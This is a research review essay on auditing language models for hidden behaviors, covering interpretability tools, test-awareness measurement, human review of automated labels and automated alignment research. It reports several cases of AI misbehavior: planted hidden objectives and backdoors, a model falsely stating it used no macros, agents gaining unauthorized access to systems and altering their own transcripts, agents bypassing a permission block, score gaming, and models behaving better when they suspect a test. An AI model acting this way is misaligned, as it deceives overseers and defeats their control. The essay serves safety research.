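An agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run, it kept a research log and a list of suspected behaviors, then named up to ten behaviors. A judge counted the run as a success if any of these matched the planted behavior. This rule is generous because an agent with one correct suspicion and nine false ones gets full credit, and in a real audit someone would have to sort through all ten.

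| Tools | Result |
|---|---|
| Chat only | About 37% success |
| A second model that writes varied prompts and collects the answers | Above 50% for the two best versions |
| Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about an activation | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviors, in one of the four groups of models |
| Steering | The best version beat chat on 6 behaviors |
| SAEs and the logit lens | Occasional help |

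The most successful tools didn't look inside the model. One planted behavior was to praise the work of Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. An agent that simply chats with the model will rarely mention working at Anthropic, so it will rarely see this behavior. A better tool had the model write messages in the role of a user. Because the model had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, some of these messages introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with lavish praise.

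Interpretability tools helped in some cases. One group of models opposed AI regulation, and chat alone never exposed this. The SAE tool listed the features most active over 50 ordinary prompts, with labels such as "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy". The agent guessed from these labels that the model had unusual views on the subject, then asked it questions to confirm the guess. The labels only had to point to the right subject for this to work, so faults in individual labels may matter less here than in monitoring.

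### Good tools in the hands of an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent by checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behavior. Several tools that did well on this check did little to raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found a few causes.

Agents often tried an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. They also followed false leads. For example, steering a model toward honesty sometimes made it show signs of a misalignment it didn't have. Some agents saw the planted behavior but dismissed it as an unimportant quirk.

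Researchers had already put a lot of work into tools that look inside a model, so the *AuditBench* results support some pessimism about new ones, which one commenter expressed. But the success rates measure the tool and the agent together, so an agent that gives up on a useful tool after five attempts makes the tool look worse than it is. A more persistent agent could change the ranking.

Success rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Behaviors learned from documents were much easier to find than the same behaviors learned from conversations. One of the two methods for preventing confession also made models considerably harder to audit than the other.

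### Turning an activation into text

An SAE gives an auditor features that someone still has to label and interpret. A natural language autoencoder instead turns a hidden state directly into a description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two copies of the subject model:

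1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$, taken from one token at a middle or late layer. The hidden state goes into the verbalizer's prompt at a point where a word would normally stand, and the verbalizer writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor receives only $z$ and produces $\hat h$, its estimate of the original hidden state.
3. Training compares $\hat h$ with $h$ and adjusts both copies to reduce the error. The reconstructor learns to predict $h$ more accurately from the text. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

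The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing $\bar h$ gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing $\bar h$.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a hidden state in place of a word. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that break off partway and asked what a language model would be thinking about at that point. Training both copies on these answers brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and training them together raised it to 0.6–0.8.

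The idea is close to OpenAI's simulation score, but here the prediction covers the whole hidden state, and the explainer learns from the result.

### Why accurate rebuilding does not make a description true

The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the preparatory training, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the rebuilding score rose.

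To check whether the descriptions contained a code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs, or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

A readable description can still contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Training probably penalizes this mistake only slightly, because the name of any Korean chronicle gives the reconstructor roughly the right topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the claims in many descriptions against the original text and found that a substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training.

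Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

These checks all test claims about what the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text. Auditors mostly want to know how the model interpreted the text, for example whether it intended to deceive, and there is no text to check such claims against. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer a likely motive that isn't in the hidden state. An SAE does a much simpler calculation, so it is less able to invent things.

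One way to test such a claim is to change the description and see whether the model's output changes too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description at the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits with mice, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. So the description had captured something that influenced the rhyme.

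### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as leads and look for other evidence to confirm them. Their most convincing example comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic.

In one case that ended in a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The model seemed to be looking for clues to the user's "real" native language.

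This suggested that someone might have translated the questions in some foreign-language training examples into English but left the answers as they were. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. Proving that these examples caused the problem would require retraining the model without them. Still, the descriptions had led to a correct guess about the data that could easily have been wrong.

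In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph confirmed that the early calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The conclusion about intent has less support, since it depends on when certain words appeared in the descriptions.

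The tool also found a more worrying case in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The model was instructed not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line stating that it had used none. The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, an idea that appeared nowhere in the model's written output.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, gives an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers steered it away from that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios, depending on the direction they used. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

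Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated how often Opus 4.6 had the same suspicion without writing it. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a judge check the descriptions for references to being tested. They counted a transcript as test-aware if the judge found at least one such reference. Two of the authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

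In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware by this measure. In seven of those, the model never said that it suspected a test. For comparison, the judge flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real programming work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The 5% threshold is weak. A result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would still mark about 5% of transcripts.

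The team got better evidence by trying to change how much the model suspected a test. Steering toward test awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the questions in 11 evaluations to look like messages from real users. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a question from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. The measure then fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

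The method also misses cases. It found less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed in a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The descriptions often didn't mention a test, even next to the words in which the model said it suspected one. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two evaluations than for estimating how often a model thinks it is being tested.

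### Agents that read the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an auditing agent, which investigated the Haiku model that had the secret objective. They ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model lacked knowledge of the published study of the test case. This choice avoided the memorization problem that Haklay and colleagues found with circuits.

The 2025 agent could find the objective with an SAE trained on text that included the fictional Oxford study, but not with an SAE trained on other text. This suggested that the agent had mostly used the SAE to search the training data. For the new experiment, the team trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on general text only.

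Agents with the autoencoder could find the objective without access to the model's training data, whereas the SAE didn't reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of this as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

This is the best result so far for automated explanations in an audit, but it has several limits. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights had already been shaped by the fictional study. The verbalizer may have recalled the study instead of reading it from the hidden state. This matters little for exposing the secret, but it weakens the conclusion that the model was internally representing reward models when it wrote the recipe.

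The choice of layer mattered too. Explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models, and an auditor with a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of separate biases that the agents found. The team had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after deciding that the old rules gave too little. The change seems reasonable, but it favors this kind of tool.

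When agents could search the text from the first phase of training, they usually found the fictional study within a few queries, and the autoencoder didn't help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from a later phase and mostly looked there.

### Neurons picked by an agent

Natural language autoencoders require training two full language models for every subject model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using the neurons a model already has, which need no extra training. Like Goodfire's neuron studies, theirs starts from the premise that single neurons are fairly easy to understand.

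To find neurons for a concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search goes through the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated label, and its J-lens reading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a way to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The J-lens helps with cases such as the "John" neuron, whose label doesn't describe its effect on the output.

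The selected neurons can serve as detectors because their activations rise when the concept appears. Researchers can also use them to steer the model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation, and researchers can add more of that vector directly.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better still. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice for a familiar kind of harm with plenty of examples. The neurons have an advantage in a search for unknown behavior, because nobody has examples of it to train a classifier on. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

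Shone and Dunlap audit a finetuned model by comparing each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original model. They tested this on models with planted backdoors (behaviors that a specific trigger sets off), models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so an auditor may be able to keep using labels written for the original model.

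They then examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Someone who tested such a model only by asking it questions could mistake this for real forgetting.

### Investigations without a planted answer

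Labs increasingly want such tools for cases where nobody knows the answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team over the previous year. The team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of neural networks and now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

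One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Real incidents are another reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during a security test. A mistake in the test environment had given them access to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation influenced the decision.

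Investigators can't always look inside the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry notes that they never mention activations or interpretability in their 91-page report, and that the main model was no longer available to them or to OpenAI's own researchers. The agents had also tried to alter their transcripts, and succeeded with parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated. Evidence from inside the model would have been especially valuable here, but such evidence exists only if someone keeps the model or records its activations.

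Long transcripts are another obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that roughly the practical limit for a single transcript. Many real audits involve longer ones, so a person or another model has to choose which parts to examine.

Above all, a real investigation has no answer key. When an agent misses a planted behavior, researchers record a failure. When it finds nothing in a real model, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find. Suppose that a model has a hidden behavior with probability $p$, and that an audit would find it with probability $d$. If the audit never raises a false alarm and comes back clean, the remaining probability is

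$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $d = 50\%$, about the rate of the better tools in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability only to 5.3%. For behaviors that the agent almost never finds, the probability barely changes.

Researchers can estimate $d$ only from planted behaviors, which may be easier to find than real ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares a finetuned model's weights with a reference model's and finds that the changes are concentrated in a few directions, which makes the planted behavior easier to isolate. A behavior that developed throughout training might not produce such concentrated changes, and researchers would have no clean version of the model for comparison.

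Anthropic has tried a more realistic test with three models trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The models did this when staff used them internally, but generally not elsewhere. Anthropic didn't train them to avoid detection, so detecting their behavior is only weak evidence that a model trying to hide would be caught. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some misbehavior confined to particular situations may be harder to find than it expects.

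When investigators don't have a known correct answer to compare against, they can still test an explanation by checking what else it implies. In the language-switching case, the explanation implied that a certain kind of faulty data existed, so the researchers could look for it. A claim about a model's motive can seldom be tested so directly. The people who sign off on such a claim then have to judge how much weight to give to agreement between methods, some of which may miss the same things.

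## What human review can catch, and whether it changes the result

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons. Checking one label for each, at five minutes a label, would take about 38,000 hours, or 19 working years. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, checking every label would cost $5.7 million. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 on writing and scoring their labels. In practice, people read only a sample, so what they catch depends on how they choose it and how well they read it.

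### What a random sample can find

Suppose a reviewer spends 25 hours on 300 random labels and finds nothing wrong. If a share $e$ of all labels is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is $(1-e)^{300}$. This chance is 5% when

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

At the usual 95% confidence, then, a clean sample still leaves room for about 4,600 wrong labels.

Rare but serious errors are even harder to find. Imagine that ten labels are dangerously wrong. One of them might describe polite phrasing, for example, when the neuron is really active while the model deceives its user. A random sample of $n$ labels out of $N$ includes at least one of the ten with probability

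$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{10}$$

| Labels read | Hours | Wrong labels that could remain if the sample is clean | Chance of including any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 4,600 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 250 | 460 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | 44 | 49% |
| 119,000 | 9,900 | 10 | 95% |

The figures in the table hold only if the reviewer recognizes every wrong label. A reviewer who notices only half of them could check 300 labels and find no errors even if 2% of all the labels, about 9,100, were wrong.

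Random samples work much better for common errors. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 4% of the labels they checked were plainly false. At that rate, a reviewer who checked 300 labels would expect to find 12 false ones, enough to put the true rate between about 2% and 7%. Random sampling is therefore reasonable for comparing two labeling methods, but poor for finding a few harmful mistakes.

### Getting more out of the same hours

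Reviewers can improve their chances by starting with the labels that matter most. They might check the 2,000 neurons most active in transcripts where the model misbehaved, which would take about 170 hours. If five of the ten dangerous labels belong to those neurons, the reviewers will read all five. A random sample of the same size would have only a 4% chance of including any of the ten. Reviewers have to rank the neurons by what they do, such as their activity in those transcripts or their effect when steered, because a search of the labels for "deception" would miss the neuron whose label wrongly mentions politeness.

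A sample chosen this way no longer gives the overall error rate directly. Reviewers can still estimate it if every label had some known chance $\pi_i$ of selection:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if label $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. A wrong label that was unlikely to be selected gets more weight because it represents many similar labels that nobody read.

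A team can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose a colleague mixes 20 wrong labels into 300 real ones, and the reviewer rejects 12 of the 20 (60%) along with 6 real labels that turn out to be wrong. The real labels probably contain about $6/0.6 = 10$ errors, or 3.3%. This is a rough estimate because, with only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

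The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A label borrowed from an unrelated neuron is too easy to spot. Deleting "to date" from the expert's label for the "so far" feature would be a better test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar test for whole studies. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to catch them with agents' help. This would show which kinds of error get past which review procedures.

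The same exercise should include labels known to be right, because reviewers reject some of those too. If 40 labels in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones will remove 24 wrong labels but also 48 right ones. The share of wrong labels falls from 4% to 1.7%.

Review also improves when people write their own label before they see the model's. A reviewer who has just read "phrases emphasizing continuity or progression in narratives" will look for narratives in the passages, and is less likely to notice that they contain "so far" than someone who has seen only the passages. Writing a label takes about as long as checking one, since Choi and colleagues' expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron. When the two labels differ, the reviewer can write a few sentences for which the labels predict different activations and run those sentences through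 the subject model, so the result doesn't depend on whose opinion counts for more.

A second model can also check the labels, but it helps most if its mistakes differ from the first model's. If each judge misses a share $m$ of the errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both will miss

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each judge misses $m = 20\%$ of errors, two judges both miss 4% of errors when their misses are independent, 12% when the correlation between their misses is $\rho = 0.5$, and 20% when they always miss the same ones. Two copies of one model probably miss nearly all the same errors. Pairing a model with one from another company should work better, and reviewers can plant errors to measure how often both models miss the same ones.

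None of these checks shows that a neuron causes what its label describes. Anyone who plans to act on a label, by building an alarm on the neuron or editing it, should first intervene on the neuron and see whether the behavior changes as expected. Barez treats a successful intervention as part of the ground truth for an explanation, and also wants the system to predict an edit's side effects. Side effects matter because almost any large change to a model will affect the behavior of interest. If turning down a supposed deception neuron also makes the model worse at writing fiction, the label was probably too narrow.

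### The case that review is a bottleneck

Human review is a bottleneck if results have to wait for it and it catches errors. Goodfire's researchers found that as agents produced more experiments, the time people needed to validate them increasingly limited progress. The researchers spent more of their time planning, supervising and reviewing, and had the agents give every notebook a timestamp and a descriptive name so that people could check it faster. Chenhao Tan (2025) described the same change, from a shortage of experiments to a shortage of trustworthy review, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on joint work with Bai.

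If nine agents each finished a study every working day, they would produce 45 studies a week. Bai and colleagues' experts spent 2.2 hours on each project. At that rate, reviewing the 45 studies would take 99 hours a week, or about two and a half people working full time.

There is also evidence that such review catches errors. Those experts found more than one problem per hour of reading, although the AI critic in that study also caught most of them.

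The harm from a backlog of unreviewed work depends on what is in it. Goodfire describes unreviewed code as deep "validation debt", because people who don't understand a program can't safely change it themselves and have to keep relying on agents. It describes unreviewed experiments as shallow debt, because a researcher can ignore them and carry on with related questions.

This distinction is useful, but an experiment can move from one category to the other. An unchecked label does little harm while it is only stored in a database. But once an auditing agent uses the label to decide where to look, and someone builds a monitor based on the agent's findings, an error in the label affects the work of people who may not know where it came from. Results therefore need review before other work depends on them, which is more manageable than reviewing everything.

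Tan concludes that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is also partly automated. Some failures are simple enough for a program to catch. One agent's "validation" step only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given, without running an experiment. Other agents claimed to have switched components off, but their code never did. Tan also admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the agent that does the evaluating. Planted errors partly address this, since they can test an AI critic as well as a person.

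### The case that review is a fig leaf

The argument that review merely lends approval rests on four claims. None of them requires a lazy reviewer.

Human review adds little when reviewers only approve labels that were already selected by score. If a program keeps the best-scoring of 25 candidate labels and people look only at those above a threshold, the scoring has settled nearly every choice before anyone reads a label. Some of those choices may also be wrong, as when the machine labels outscored the experts'.

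Checking the score can be a better use of time than checking labels, because a fault in the score affects every label it selects. Parkhamchuk and Payne read what their agent did between attempts and learned that it was gaming its score. But a lab gets this benefit only if someone regularly compares the score with blind human labels and the lab is willing to change the score when the two disagree.

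Another claim is that reviewers see only the evidence the model collected. People supervising agents can face a similar problem. Goodfire saw agents try to install software and, when a permission setting blocked them, install it through the notebook tool, which bypassed the setting. Someone who restricted only the first route would have had less control than they thought.

Reviewers can avoid this by getting the complete record and running their own tests. They may also have information that the model lacks. Barez imagines a doctor who reads that a medical model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the condition is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which iron deficiency looks different, and sees the mistake at once. The explanation is useful because it shows an assumption that the doctor can check against outside knowledge.

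Looking at the raw evidence can change a conclusion, as it did for Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron. But that correction favors the essay's thesis, and the people who made it presumably knew what the thesis was. The evidence would be stronger if reviewers had judged the same passages mixed with random pairs, without knowing which were which.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training agents to help people check them. The agents would make claims that people can test, and would earn a reward if people did better with their help. Under the proposal, a language model could also stand in for the person during training. This would make the training affordable, but the result would again depend on how well a model predicts what people will understand.

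The third claim is that experts disagree, so approval depends on who does the review. Tan notes that human reviewers differ even over what it means for a finding to generalize. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark from its fellowship program that uses experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of safety research proposals. Although the researchers discussed their disagreements and the benchmark includes only judgments they felt strongly about, estimated agreement was only 77%.

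Disagreement of this size is a reason to use several reviewers. If two people agree 77% of the time because each is independently right with probability $q$, then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77, \qquad q \approx 0.87$$

A majority of three such reviewers would be right about 95% of the time. The calculation fails if the reviewers share a bias, or if there is no right answer. Labels are an easier case than research proposals, because a disagreement about when a neuron fires usually leads to a test.

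The last claim is that nobody can reject results at this scale. If 38% of the labels for Llama's neurons failed review, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, someone would have to replace 174,000 labels, which would take more than five years by hand. A reviewer who knows that no replacement is available may start to accept labels that are merely good enough.

Factories deal with the same problem by accepting or rejecting whole batches. A reviewer could treat each of the model's 32 layers as a batch, check 100 labels from each, and send back any layer with more than five wrong labels in its sample. The checking would take about 270 hours. A layer with 2% wrong labels would pass 98% of the time, and one with 10% wrong labels would pass only 6% of the time. Relabeling a layer costs around $650 at Choi and colleagues' prices, and is likely to repeat the same errors unless the reviewer also changes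 something, such as the prompt or the explainer.

All four replies depend on the lab giving reviewers time, access and the power to stop a result. If it doesn't, the fig-leaf argument is correct for that lab, even if its reviewers are excellent.

### Twenty-eight researchers and an automated search

Chen and colleagues tested how much people add when an automated system does the research, though the research was on alignment training rather than interpretability. They chose ten well-known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth), and gave each failure to five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and checked the score.

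For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the distance to perfect performance that a method covers:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

The overall result is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. It is zero unless the method improves every one of them, and a method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified.

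For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents passed it after an average of 6.4 hours.

On deception, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but these figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figure averages the best method from each run and the researchers' averages all the human proposals.

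The rules also favored the agents, which could see their scores and work on whichever was low. The researchers could not test their ideas, so a single weak benchmark could reduce a good idea's score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would let people revise their work, as two researchers did for seven days in Anthropic's earlier project with nine copies of Claude.

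The number of attempts matters as well. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the people about four. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, the winner would come from the agents with probability

$$\frac{150}{150+4} \approx 97\%$$

They would win on all seven failures more than 80% of the time. The study therefore shows that a system able to test 150 ideas gets better results than people who can't test theirs, but not that Claude's ideas are better. The system was also cheaper. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, not counting the hardware for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

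Chen and colleagues then tested whether people could help by giving the agents a starting idea. They compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. Both groups did about equally well. Giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea didn't help either.

This is better evidence than the contest, because the two sets of runs differed only in their starting point. But it doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary, as the paper points out. All the agents began by reading published research, and they mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. Removing the literature review lowered the sycophancy result from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

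People also made the scores meaningful by picking the failures, validating the benchmarks and keeping one benchmark secret from the agents. When the agents could optimize only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalize. Labels selected with a single score probably don't generalize either.

An AI monitor read each method's code before a separate program scored the method, with no human approval required. The agents also had to describe every method in a short paper before they saw its results, and a second monitor rejected the method if the paper and the code didn't match. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

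On TASTE, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, which on 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. Good judgment likely matters less when a trial takes half an hour and the score is reliable, which would explain why human ideas did not help more even if models judge proposals much worse than people do. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only in tasks that last for days. An agent would have far fewer attempts at such tasks, so choosing the right idea would matter much more.

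### When there is no benchmark

Interpretability rarely has such a score. Nobody has a list of what Llama's neurons really do, for example. Researchers know the correct answer when they plant a behavior in a model or build a network from a known program, but only for those test cases. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents can't work on a failure too new or rare to have a benchmark.

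Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this is where automation is most likely to mislead people. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe. The plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, where scheming means pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the plan could fail even if the AI agents doing this work are not scheming and are trying to help.

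The argument begins with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an interpretability result reveals about a model's future behavior. An agent trained on human approval of this work learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry. Eventually, the agents' arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

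Adding up the evidence creates a further problem, even if every individual study is sound. Take ten studies that each halve the odds that a model is scheming, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{10}} \approx 0.1\%$$

But suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models represent their goals, and there is a 20% chance that it is wrong and the studies are worthless. The probability is then

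$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 50\% \approx 10\%$$

This is a hundred times higher. The numbers are invented, but the paper describes the same situation. A reviewer who checked each of the ten studies perfectly would still miss it. An audit could easily have this weakness if one company's models write the labels, score them and investigate the suspicious ones.

Scientists in other fields make such mistakes too, and later experiments usually correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous model.

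The weakest step in the argument is the claim that errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research. The paper gives good reasons to expect this but doesn't measure it, and it acknowledges that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The argument also gives little weight to an advantage of agents, which is that they can leave a complete record of their code, outputs and failed attempts, as people rarely do. Lee and colleagues found most of the errors they reported in agents' papers by comparing the papers with such records. The records are less useful when someone misinterprets a correct result, which is the kind of mistake the argument is mainly about.

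Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to test review on such tasks. Researchers could give non-specialists questions that only specialists find easy, and see which procedures help them reach the specialist's answer. They could also use research finished after a model's training data ends, so the outcome is known but the model can't have memorized it. To reduce the amount people must review, an agent could condense a large body of work into a few new studies. Its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original work's conclusions from those studies alone.

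### Whether people have to understand the result

People who approve a result they can't fully assess might still rely on it because it works. Researchers disagree about whether that is reason enough.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, was "a little suspicious" of automated interpretability in a 2024 interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast (published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Anthropic was already using Claude to label features. Olah was suspicious partly because of a wish for humans to understand neural networks for themselves. Olah compared this attitude to that of mathematicians who don't accept a proof by computer, and admitted that the other reasons might be rationalizations.

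The more practical reason was trust. A programmer has to trust the compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, and a corrupted compiler can corrupt the next one. Similarly, an AI system that checks other AI systems might itself be unsafe, and a dishonest explainer could mislead automated scoring. Olah didn't consider this a big concern at the time, but wondered whether people could rely on very powerful systems to audit one another.

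Barez also puts human understanding at the center, but the doctor in the example only needs to know which assumption the model made about the patient, not how the model works. This is easier to achieve than Olah's goal, and a lab can measure it by comparing how many of the model's mistakes doctors catch with and without the explanation.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and now sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend validating research on proxy tasks, which stand in for a real safety problem and have a measurable result. They also advise trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and limiting the time spent on open-ended exploration. Under this approach, researchers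 can trust an explanation if it improves a measurable result, whether or not it gives anyone a sense of understanding.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a metric, and not mix the two goals. A verbalizer that turns activations into text can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, so a tool that improves a metric may still give a false account of the model.

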